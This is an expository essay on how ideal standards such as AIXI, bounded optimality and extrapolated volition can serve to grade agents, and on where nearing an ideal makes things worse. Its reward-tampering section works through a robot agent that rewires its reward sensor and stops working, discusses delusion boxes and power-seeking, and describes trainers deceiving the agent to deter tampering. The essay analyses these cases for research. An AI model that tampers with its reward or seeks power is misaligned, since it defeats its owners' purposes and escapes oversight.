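Context tree weighting is safe because a rule based on the last 24 bits is too simple to simulate a world with inhabitants. If Christiano's argument is right, the danger appears only as the mixture includes more complex programs, which also brings it closer to the ideal. Several steps of the argument are still informal, and nobody has exhibited a malign program of this kind. The argument is a reason not to base an irreversible decision on one forecast, but it doesn't show that the prior predicts badly in general.

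### Seizing the reward

AIXI maximizes a reward it receives through some channel, and its formula doesn't include what the designers meant the reward to measure. If the agent can take over the channel, it may get more reward by setting the reward itself. Tom Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.6 per step for doing its task. It can instead spend five steps rewiring its reward sensor, receiving nothing during those steps, and then receive 1 at every step without working. Over m steps, the task yields 0.6m and tampering yields m − 5, so tampering yields more once m is greater than 12.5. The table shows what planners with different look-aheads do over 1,000 steps if they replan at every step.

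| Look-ahead in steps | Planned reward, task | Planned reward, tampering | Total reward received | Steps of work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 0 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 7 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 7.8 | 8 | 995 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 995 | 995 | 0 |

The planner with the full look-ahead is the ideal here. Extending a planner's look-ahead from 12 to 13 steps makes its actions and reward match the ideal's. For the robot's owner, the same change turns a machine that always works into one that never does. The tampering planner hasn't made an error by its own standard, so more computing power would not correct it.

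Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied a more general version in 2011. They imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its own inputs, and considered four AIXI-like agents, one each seeking reward, a goal, accurate predictions and knowledge. They argued that all but the knowledge-seeking agent would use the box constantly. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites later work by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the claim that AIXI would arguably seek power at the expense of its creators, whatever form of reward they chose.

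The specialist who answered Bensinger thinks that trainers could prevent tampering, at least for a time, by punishing early attempts and deceiving the agent about its chances of success. Suppose the robot in the example believes that tampering may fail and leave it with nothing. Over 1,000 steps, it will keep working if it thinks the chance of failure is above about 40%. AIXI explores only when it expects exploring to bring more reward, so it might never discover that the belief was false.

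For this purpose, the specialist considers it an advantage that AIXI is not guaranteed to eventually do nearly as well as possible, and expects agents that explore more to be harder to control. Weak exploration, which is a fault by the standard of asymptotic optimality, is therefore a safeguard here. But if the safeguard depends on deceiving the agent, better prediction may remove it, and the specialist concedes that the deception could be very hard to keep up for long. A trainer who could actually stop most attempts would be in a stronger position, because the agent would be right to expect failure.

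### Putting the agent inside its world

The most direct way to account for embeddedness is to use one Solomonoff prior to predict the whole history, including the agent's actions. In their paper on embeddedness, Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI and study it in a trivial environment that gives a reward of 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0.

AIXI's mixture gives the true rewards at least some fixed positive probability, however long the history. But under the joint model, that probability shrinks to zero for some sequences of actions. The proof uses adversarially chosen actions, which joint AIXI might never choose itself. With a normalized prior, the model learns every deterministic environment, but whether this extends to random ones is an open question.

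Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, are a more thorough repair. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. One can ask it whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above p, for any program and any number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is higher than p and "no" if it is lower, but it may answer at random if they are equal.

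This freedom removes the contradiction in diagonal arguments like Putnam's. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may answer randomly.

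The oracle also determines how to divide the missing probability when a program might never halt, so every program's probabilities sum to one. A mixture of all the programs that use the oracle is then itself in the class it mixes. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor is not in its own class, because it is only limit computable and so is harder to compute than the hypotheses it mixes.

An AIXI built on a reflective oracle can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, mainly because some reflective oracles are limit computable, which gives the agent an anytime algorithm. But the approach still assumes unlimited computing power, which is a serious limitation because it isn't clear how the agent would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

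*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) shows that the repair improves prediction. Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that the ordinary prior M can fail to learn the even-bit rule, but the reflective predictor always learns it. The proof compares the reflective predictor with a second predictor that follows the rule on even bits and copies the first one's forecasts on odd bits. Because the reflective predictor belongs to its own class, the second predictor does too, and the usual regret bound applies.

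The theorem also covers rules that only restrict a probability to a range, such as "between 60% and 70% after two 1s". If the length of the rule's description plus a fixed constant is 100 bits, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ten percentage points is at most about 3,500.

The repair changes grading mainly by adding strategies that use the ideal's own forecasts to the comparison class. The repaired ideal keeps up with these strategies, and an approximation could aim for a limited form of this. But the ideal now depends on the choice of oracle as well as reference machine. Kusum also proves that two predictors can assign every string probabilities within a factor of two of each other even though no program could compute one predictor from the other, so predictors with similar probabilities aren't always interchangeable.

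Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence goes furthest in treating the agent as part of its environment. In its most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The theory seems to gain realism but lose any clear basis for ranking agents.

### Changing what the agent maximizes

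In their paper on value, Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's total reward with a utility function, which can rank whole histories of actions and observations in almost any way. They require the function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future make little difference. Without continuity, there may be no ideal. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing it one step later is always better, so no policy is best. An agent that always waited for the larger reward would never press the button, and so would get no reward.

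A more general utility function lets designers specify a better aim, but they still have to choose that aim and decide what the function should rank. If it ranks histories of actions and observations, an agent with a delusion box may still be able to manufacture the observations that score highest.

AIXI's probabilities, like M's, can sum to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output, which leaves the meaning of the missing probability ambiguous. It is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies and receives no reward afterward. Wyeth and Hutter propose to treat it as ignorance instead, and to value each policy by the worst rewards that could follow.

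The two readings can recommend opposite actions. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction. The rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the steps after the interaction ends are given the worst possible reward, which is 1 because the environment never gives less, and always taking the risk is worth 4/3.

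The two readings of the missing probability agree if 0 is the lowest possible reward. When rewards are negative, Martin, Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016, the death reading has the odd result that dying looks better than carrying on. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real danger of death. Anyone who grades agents by their value under AIXI's prior therefore has to choose a reading first, and choosing the other one may reverse the grades.

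### Finding a flaw without running the ideal

We can find these faults without running AIXI. Some follow from its definition, such as its inability to include a second AIXI among its hypotheses. Others appear in worlds small enough for us to work out exactly what the ideal would do. The example of the robot that rewires its sensor takes only arithmetic to analyze, and a fault that appears in such a simple case is unlikely to depend on how much the ideal can compute.

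One can also give a series of approximations increasing resources and measure their usefulness separately from their score under the ideal. In the robot example, reward rises from 600 to 995 at a look-ahead of 13, so an examiner has to count steps of work to see the collapse.

A fall in usefulness doesn't prove that the ideal is flawed, because limited agents can also become less useful as they approach a sound ideal. Computing the ideal exactly in a small version of the problem can help distinguish these cases. A steady rise in usefulness doesn't prove that the ideal is sound either. If rewiring the sensor took 50 steps instead of 5, tampering would benefit the agent only if it looked more than 125 steps ahead, so an examiner who stopped at 100 would find nothing wrong.

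A malign prior would be harder to detect this way, because its average loss would be very low until the decision the manipulators were waiting for. Testing for it would require weighting errors by importance, but even then, programs that can recognize a test could predict accurately throughout it.

All of these methods need some measure of usefulness that doesn't come from the ideal. A rough and partial measure is often enough to expose a fault, even if it is too limited to replace the ideal. For example, the owner of a cleaning robot can see that the floor is still dirty without being able to define a perfect agent.

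## When moving closer to a sound ideal makes things worse

An ideal can be right for an agent with unlimited computing power and still be a bad model for a limited one. A perfect chess player might give up its queen because it sees a forced win thirty moves ahead. A program that looks only six moves ahead could copy the sacrifice, fail to find the rest of the plan and lose a game it would otherwise have drawn. The sacrifice is the right move for a player who can follow it up, but a grader who rewards each resemblance to perfect play would also give the program credit for it, even though it lost the game.

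### Fixing one fault at a time

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave the problem its best-known form in 1956, in their theory of the second best. Economists had worked out conditions that a perfectly efficient economy would meet. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if an economy can't meet one of them, meeting the others may no longer be the best policy.

Suppose a factory can sell Q tonnes of its product a day at a price of 10 − Q dollars per tonne. Each tonne costs $2 to make and causes $3 of pollution damage, which the factory doesn't pay for. In an efficient economy, several producers would compete and each would pay a pollution tax of $3 per tonne. The table gives the total daily benefit to society, which is the product's value to buyers minus production costs and pollution damage.

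| | No pollution tax | Tax of $3 per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| One producer | $12.00 (4 tonnes) | $9.38 (2.5 tonnes) |
| Competing producers | $8.00 (8 tonnes) | $12.50 (5 tonnes) |

The economy with both faults, a monopoly and untaxed pollution, is close to the ideal, and correcting either fault alone makes it worse. The monopoly keeps output low to hold up the price, untaxed pollution pushes output up, and the two effects nearly cancel. If nobody can break up the monopoly, the government should subsidize the factory by $2 per tonne rather than tax it, which would raise output to the ideal 5 tonnes.

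*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* states the general result that if an economy violates two or more of the ideal conditions, removing one violation may not help, and adding another might. This doesn't mean that partial steps usually do harm. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that meeting the conditions one at a time is the best policy in quite general circumstances. Lipsey (2012) rejects that conclusion in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, arguing that the effect of any one change depends on its context.

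The mathematics isn't specific to economics, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem to the choice of abstract moral and political principles. The theorem also seems to apply to the design of agents. For example, removing the random actions from the training of Veness and colleagues' agent would have made it more like AIXI in one respect, but it would then have explored very little because it looked only a short way ahead.

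### Professor Procrastinate

In the factory example, the obstacle is outside the person choosing the policy. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described a case in 1986 where the obstacle is the agent's own later conduct. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate, the best-qualified person, to review a book. He could accept and write an excellent review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review on time. Suppose an excellent review is worth 10, an adequate one 6 and no review 0.

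Possibilists judge an option by the best outcome the agent could still bring about after choosing it, so they conclude that Procrastinate ought to accept. Actualists judge it by what would actually happen, so they conclude that he ought to decline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* explains that the two sides disagree about whether facts about how people would freely act help determine their obligations.

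Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, which has the awkward implication that Procrastinate ought to say no and also ought to say yes and then write the review, though he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their answer, which is that he ought to say no only because he wouldn't write the review. If he did say yes and write it, that reason would disappear, and he would have done everything he ought. A common complaint is that this lets people escape a duty by being unreliable.

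The complaint matters less when we are grading a program rather than blaming a person. We then need to know which later steps the designer can change. If Procrastinate would write the review with probability p, accepting is worth 10p on average, so he should accept only if p is above 60%. A time management course that raises p from 10% to 50% makes him a better reviewer, but he should still decline.

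AIXI's formula is possibilist because it assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step. Actualists would give AIXI the same advice, since AIXI would in fact take those actions. But a limited planner that uses the same formula will agree to write reviews and then not write them.

### Approximate coherence

Philosophers who study belief face a similar problem. An ideally rational person's degrees of belief, or credences, are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability. Nobody achieves this for all their beliefs at once. Julia Staffel, in her book *Unsettled Thoughts*, therefore treats rationality as a matter of degree and measures incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent credences. This measure is useful only if being closer is better in some way.

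Suppose someone has a credence of 0.8 in a claim A and 0.6 in not-A, although coherent credences would add up to 1. If A is true, the ideal credences are 1 and 0, so the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. The table compares these credences with three alternatives. The last column gives the squared distance to the nearest coherent pair.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false | Incoherence |
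|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0 |

The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. Moving there, or only halfway there, lowers the error whether or not A is true. De Bona and Staffel proved in 2017 that moving incoherent credences any part of the way along the straight line to the nearest coherent ones lowers the error in every possible case, for squared error and a range of similar measures. Moving all the way from 0.8 and 0.6 lowers the error by 0.08 in both cases, which is the original degree of incoherence. In general, the degree of incoherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that the person could have guaranteed.

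But the theorem covers only that direction. The pair 0.8 and 0.2 is just as coherent as 0.6 and 0.4, so a grader who measures only incoherence would give both full marks. Yet moving to the first pair raises the error from 0.80 to 1.28 if A is false, and it reduces error on average only if the probability of A is above 60%.

Comparisons between different people have the same weakness. Someone with credences of 0.1 in A and 0.8 in not-A has an incoherence of only 0.005, but an error of 1.45 if A is true. This person passes up less guaranteed accuracy than the one with credences of 0.8 and 0.6, but that is only a small merit if A is true.

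Staffel also appeals to betting losses. A person with credences of 0.8 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation would pay $1.40 for a pair of bets that always returns $1, and a suitable move towards coherence reduces both this sure loss and the error. Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, thinks the argument needs a small change. Avoiding sure losses is not enough to make credences a good guide to action. Someone with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 faces no sure loss but may still bet heavily on a falsehood.

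*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that an incoherent person who updates on new evidence by the Bayesian rule can become more or less coherent depending on the data. For example, suppose someone gives a fire alarm a 10% chance of sounding, but gives "alarm and fire" 8% and "alarm and no fire" 8%. The last two should add up to 10% but add up to 16%. If the alarm sounds, the rule divides each by 10%, which leaves the person 80% sure that there is a fire and 80% sure that there isn't. If it stays silent, and the credences for that case were coherent, the person ends up coherent. Following the ideal reasoner's rule can therefore widen a gap of 6 percentage points to 60. To address the problem of updating, De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, extend one of the main arguments for the Bayesian rule and derive from it a property that a good updating plan should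 have even if its user starts out incoherent.

### Why study the ideal at all?

Carr (2021), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends studying perfect reasoners but accepts that distance from them is a poor guide. She writes that "second-best need not be what's quantitatively closest to best".

One of Carr's examples is a man who goes straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Lagrange's theorem that every whole number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, and a perfect reasoner could make it in one step. But we would call an ordinary person who did so irrational, because it looks like a lucky guess. Her explanation, which draws on work by Sinan Dogramaci, is that we criticize each other's reasoning to make testimony trustworthy. A community can keep track of only a few rules of inference, so it settles on a manageable set by convention and rejects the rest, including some that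 never lead to error.

Carr argues that we judge perfect and imperfect reasoners by the same ranking but hold different limitations fixed. A library requires borrowers to return books on time and to pay a fine if they don't. The ideal borrower never pays a fine because they are never late. A late borrower who refuses to pay is more like the ideal in that respect than one who pays, but has broken two rules instead of one.

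It is hard to decide which limitations to hold fixed. We excuse people for forgetting things and calculating slowly, but not for overrating their own driving, although all three are common and people can improve at them. Carr thinks that any line between the limitations we excuse and those we don't is a matter of convention or context. She concludes that only the standards for perfect reasoners can be independent of both, so only they can reveal the fundamental nature of good reasoning.

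Amartya Sen argued that we can compare political arrangements without an ideal theory, just as we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr replies that our conventions are supposed to help us reach the truth, that better conventions would be available if we had fewer limitations, and that with no limitations we would arrive at the ideal standards. This is a good reason to study the ideal, but it doesn't help us compare two conventions that both fall far short of it.

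*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) challenges Carr's claim more directly. It argues that studying idealized reasoners alone cannot establish robust norms, because we must confirm that the central results also hold in other settings. It adds that understanding the fundamental nature of these norms requires the methods of non-ideal epistemology. In *Opportunity Costs and Resource Allocation Problems*, Begby (2023) goes beyond philosophers' usual question of whether a person's evidence supports a particular belief, and explores norms for how competently a finite mind conducts its thinking as a whole.

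### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, propose a standard that takes limits into account from the start. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better in the same environments:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is the average value of the results when M runs program l in the environments **E**. The definition ranks programs rather than actions. In chess, for example, a program that searches to the end of the game would choose a perfect move, but it might take $10^{50}$ times too long, so it would lose on time under tournament rules. Some program must still do at least as well as every other on a given computer.

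They illustrate the idea with a program that has three ways to reach a decision. The first takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and gives one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and gives one worth 0.7. The program must act at a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, and it earns nothing if it has no answer by then. The table gives the average value of each method on its own.

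| Method | Original machine | Machine twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| first | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| second | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| third | 0.21 | 0.455 |

An agent that could compute instantly would always use the third method and earn 0.7. On the original machine, a program that copies this choice earns less than one that uses the second method. On the faster machine, copying the ideal earns the most. Running several methods in sequence doesn't beat the best single method in either column, but it can in other cases. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation of a mail-sorting machine, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network when letters arrived every ten seconds, with no extra hardware.

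Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the same idea to human thinking and call it resource rationality. They ask whether a mental shortcut is the best use of limited time and brainpower, instead of counting every departure from perfect reasoning as an error. Suppose a person makes a series of choices between two options, and acting on each choice takes ten seconds. After two seconds of thought, they pick the better option 70% of the time. If they think three times, for six seconds in total, and go with the majority, they pick it 78% of the time. They make 3.5 good choices a minute with one thought per choice but only 2.9 with three, slightly fewer than the 3.0 they would make by guessing immediately.

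The same reasoning applies to coherence. The person with credences of 0.8 and 0.6 could spend ten spare minutes either working out the nearest coherent pair or looking up a relevant record. Suppose the record would lead them to 0.9 and 0.3. If A is true, their squared error would be 0.32 after working out the coherent pair and 0.10 after looking up the record, even though the record would leave them with credences that add up to 1.2.

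### Is bounded optimality easier to apply?

Bounded optimality has one clear advantage over the uncomputable ideals. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so given a simulation of the environments and a definite measure of success, a computer could in principle try them all and find the best. In practice there are far too many to try, since the computer Russell and Subramanian consider, with 8 megabytes of memory, can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs.

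The search is manageable if it is limited to programs with a simple structure. For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian had 40 networks to choose from, which can form about a trillion sequences in order of increasing quality. Their method finds the best sequence in roughly a million steps. They also prove an error bound for a program that learns its decision methods from experience. If each learned method is within 0.02 of the best method with the same running time, and each estimate of a method's quality is within 0.01 of the truth, the finished program's value is within 0.04 of the optimum. No such bound is available for a forecast that is only limit computable. But Russell and Subramanian's bound compares the program only with others that run a fixed sequence of methods, so a program with a completely different design might do much better.

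Without such a restriction, a grader can show that a program falls short by producing a better one and running both on the same machine. This test is fair and practical, and it doesn't require knowing what the ideal would do. But failing to find a better program shows little, since the search may have missed one. The result also depends on the choice of environments and the measure of success. If the grader chooses these badly, the program that scores best may not be the best one for the intended task.

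The best program may also change whenever the hardware changes, as in the example with three methods. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, in all sufficiently complex environments, its worst-case results on a machine faster by some fixed factor k are at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. This looser standard allows general theorems, such as one showing that a single program can cope with many kinds of deadline by running, in turn, programs designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. In the example with three methods, a machine four times as fast is enough for such a program to match the best one designed for that deadline.

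No finite set of tests can show that a program fails the looser standard, because its defender can answer any bad result by saying that k should be larger or that the environment wasn't complex enough. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with a program that meets the standard unless k were enormous, but the definition sets no limit on k.

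## Idealized reflection and extrapolated volition

Bounded optimality takes a measure of success as given, and idealized reflection is one way to choose that measure. On this view, what is good for a person, or right in general, is whatever someone in a much better position to judge would favour. We could then grade a program that advises people, or acts for them, by how close its verdicts come to that judge's.

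### Whose verdict counts

Roderick Firth gave the ideal observer its standard modern form in 1952. On his account, to call an act right is to claim that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows every nonmoral fact, can imagine them all vividly, has no personal stake and no passions about the people involved, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Firth leaves out knowledge of moral facts because including it would make the definition circular.

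Later theories replace this stranger with an improved version of the person concerned. Loeb (1995) calls these full-information theories of a person's good "enormously popular". In Richard Brandt's version, which Velleman (1988) describes in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, the person goes over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. The facts are those that the science of the day accepts or that public evidence supports. Others require more, and Murphy (1999) points out that Henry Sidgwick and Peter Railton both require full information. For example, a feverish patient in 1750 who wanted a doctor to bleed him might well have kept that desire after studying the medicine of his time, but not after learning what bleeding does.

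In "Moral Realism" (1986), Railton imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind and circumstances. He calls the resulting person A+. A's good is what A+ would want A to want, which can differ from what A+ wants for himself. A+ has nothing left to learn but may still want A to learn more. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make things worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. A+'s wishes rank A's options, and Railton says this ranking lets us call A's actual wants better or worse approximations of what is best for him.

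Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) appeals to what people would want if they were fully rational. Overton (1996), reviewing a later paper by Smith, distinguishes treating that rational self as an adviser to someone in one's present state of mind from treating it as an example to copy. In Smith's example, a squash player has just lost and is so angry that he will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. His rational self wouldn't be angry and would shake hands, but would advise him to leave the court. Smith prefers to treat the rational self as an adviser, which avoids the error of the chess program that copies a sacrifice it can't follow up.

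Smith also holds that there are moral reasons only if all fully rational people would converge in their desires. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) argues that his earlier book gave the wrong account of what makes it possible to criticize desires for things wanted for their own sake, and he looks for a better one in the metaphysics of agency.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea to humanity as a whole. It proposes that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his volition is for box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve, believing that this will protect others. His real motive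 is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe how such an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread is unpredictability in what a person would come to want. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if given one and complain if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. He proposes that the AI should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and that it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop visibly and safely instead of guessing. He presented the proposal tentatively and warned that he might scrap it within a year.

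### Two reasons there is no answer key

A process of reflection may take too long to run, or its definition may not determine an answer, which no amount of computing power can fix. Extrapolated volition has both problems. As an example of the second, Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%, but the result depends on how the preferences are weighted. If each muddled preference counts a tenth as much as a clear one, the minority wins 10 to 6, but if it counts a fifth as much, the majority wins 12 to 10. Yudkowsky calls his quantities ad hoc and gives no formula for them, and Tarleton (2010), in a restatement also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, still lists underspecified areas for further research.

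The order of reflection can matter as much as the weights. Ana is deciding whether to leave her savings to her family or to strangers in greater need, and she is evenly torn. Book P argues for strangers and book Q for family. Each book also affects how she reads the other, because P makes appeals to family look like excuses and Q makes impartial arguments look cold. Suppose each book closes a fraction of the gap between her view and its conclusion, and that this fraction equals her current agreement with the book. If L is her leaning towards strangers, on a scale from 0 to 1, reading P changes it to L + L(1 − L), and reading Q changes it to L − L(1 − L).

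If she reads P first, she goes from 50% to 75%. She is then only 25% in sympathy with Q, so Q moves her a quarter of the way towards zero, to about 56%. If she reads Q first, she ends at about 44%. The table shows the results if she keeps rereading the two books in the same order.

| Times she has read both books | Leaning towards strangers, P first | Leaning towards strangers, Q first |
|---|---|---|
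| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 2 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Both versions of Ana have the same information, and simple arithmetic is enough to calculate where each ends up. Following Brandt's instruction to go over the facts repeatedly only moves them further apart. Averaging the two results gives 50%, where she started.

A Bayesian who learns two facts ends up with the same beliefs in either order, so a defender of the ideal could object that Ana reasons badly. This is fair if the books are evidence about some further fact. If there is no such fact, the Bayesian rule doesn't determine how an argument should change what she cares about. Yudkowsky would probably treat her case as spread and have the AI leave her options open until she decides. He also allows that different starting definitions of volition may lead to different end points, each the best by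 its own criterion. He says he would accept any of them that gave people a nice place to live, but judging whether one does requires a further standard.

### Objections to the ideal judge

Sobel (1994) and Rosati (1995) argued that no single mind could hold full information about all the lives a person might lead. Knowing a life from the inside seems to require the outlook that goes with it. Someone who remembers ten years as a touring musician can't also know what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community without hearing of any other way to live. In one proposed repair, the judge lives each life in turn, forgets it before the next one, and recovers all the memories at the end. But the judge must have some particular personality when comparing the memories, and a different personality might rank the lives differently.

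If this is right, the fully informed judge is impossible, which is worse for a grader than if simulating the judge only took too much computation. One could instead compare two lives at a time, with a separate judge for each pair. But the judges might then prefer the first life to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, which gives no ranking. The objection is much weaker for narrow questions, since we can see that Lonnie shouldn't drink the milk without surveying every possible life.

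David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks value depends on our attitudes should idealize those attitudes. We trust a person with good eyesight and a working watch to tell us the time because there is a fact about the time that they are likely to get right. But if a thing's value consists only in someone wanting it, better conditions can't make the wanting more accurate.

One reply is that people want things under some description, and the description can be false. Lonnie wants the milk because he thinks it will settle his stomach. Railton can go further, because he holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wishes it. This would help a grader, because a doctor can test for dehydration without simulating Lonnie-Plus. But the example is easy because nobody disputes that Lonnie should feel better. Ana has made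 no mistake about what her money would do, so correcting factual errors would not settle her question.

Someone also has to choose the conditions of idealization. Full information is the easiest to justify, since few people want a decision to rest on a factual mistake. But it doesn't determine how to weigh a neat principle against a strong intuition, or whether the judge should be calm or deeply moved. Ana's present preferences may not settle these questions, because she may be as torn about procedures as about her savings. Even if she has a clear preference, she could be wrong about which procedure to trust, and it is unclear why her views on how to reflect should outrank her views on what matters.

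Appealing to the procedure Ana would choose after reflection is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what she would choose. Nearly any procedure can also win her approval once she has gone through it. If she reads P first and becomes certain, she will approve of that order because she will think the other would have led her to neglect people in need. If she reads Q first, she will be just as grateful for having done so. Yudkowsky's design is deliberately circular. It starts with a reasonable procedure and uses it to work out what procedure people would want instead. He accepts that the programmers have to choose the first version, and that their choice may have huge effects.

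A more modest view treats idealized selves as advisers whom the actual person may overrule. This view does not require finding a single correct idealization, but it means we can no longer measure a program's error by how far it departs from any one adviser's recommendations.

### Partial tests

A grader who doesn't know everything reflection would lead to might still look for signs that a judgement would survive it. One sign is that all admissible idealizations agree on the judgement. Ana would give her savings to different people depending on which book she read first, but she wouldn't burn the money in either case. A grader can therefore mark a program wrong for advising her to burn it, without deciding which book she should read first.

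Checking whether different reading orders lead to the same verdict soon becomes difficult. Ten books can be read in 3,628,800 orders, and simulating even one requires a good model of the reader. With such a model, an examiner could test a random sample of orders. If 300 all led to the same verdict, the examiner could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all orders lead to a different one.

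But all the orders might agree for a bad reason. Suppose one of the ten books describes an experience so addictive that every reader tries it and then cares about nothing else. The examiner would then find that every order leads to the same values. We could exclude the book as brainwashing, but we would need a way to recognize brainwashing. One suggestion is to exclude any influence that would have worked whatever its content. That test would also exclude growing fond of one's home town, which people tend to do wherever they grow up, and it would miss a book that could persuade people of only one thing.

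Requiring unanimity can also reject sound judgements. If a single reading order out of 3.6 million left Ana indifferent to torture, "torture is wrong" would fail the test. Requiring agreement among 99% of the orders would fix this, but someone would then have to decide how much each order counts, and that choice is as unconstrained as the choice of reference machine for a Solomonoff prior.

Stability under further reflection is easier to observe, because it requires following only one line of thought. Testing for it would expose a view that collapses as soon as its holder hears the obvious objection, but Ana's case shows that it establishes little else. After two rounds with P first, she leans 65% towards giving the money to strangers, and she ends up certain of it even if she reverses the order from then on. An examiner who tested her this way would conclude that her view was robust, and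 would conclude the same about the opposite view if she had started with Q. A person who refuses to read anything unwelcome would pass the test even more easily.

Some good reasoners would fail a test that requires their views to settle. For example, someone who lives for a thousand years and discovers one of her own prejudices every century would never reach settled views, even though each revision improves them. As with any limit, no finite period of stability guarantees that a view won't change the next day.

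Another safeguard is to let the actual person approve each step. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his decision is final. This protects people from helpers who claim to know their true wishes, which is probably the most important thing any of these tests could do.

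It matters a great deal which version of the person gives approval. If the original person has to approve the final result, the test can block moral progress. Yudkowsky imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans in 1800. He suggests that even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and that some might wonder whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. If each later self approves only the next step, these objections carry less weight, but someone who chooses the order of the steps can steer the result. A helper who wanted Ana's money to go to strangers could offer her P first. She would gladly agree to read each book, and would never regret a step she had approved.

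Yudkowsky also considers a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answers only yes or no. A veto could stop an obvious disaster. But the judge would have the same trouble as the Americans of 1800, because even a good future would contain things that horrify people today. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a sound design would need such a judge.

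### Could a market in values work?

The logical induction criterion requires only that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner's prices, without defining the ideal reasoner's probabilities. A similar criterion for values would be very useful, since we could then grade a program's value judgements without first agreeing on the right ones. The table gives the most natural counterpart for values of each part of the criterion.

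| Part of the criterion | In mathematics | Possible counterpart for values |
|---|---|---|
| deductive process | a theorem prover | a growing record of judgements that people have settled after reflection |
| trader | an efficient program that bets on sentences | an efficient critic that bets on which judgements will survive |
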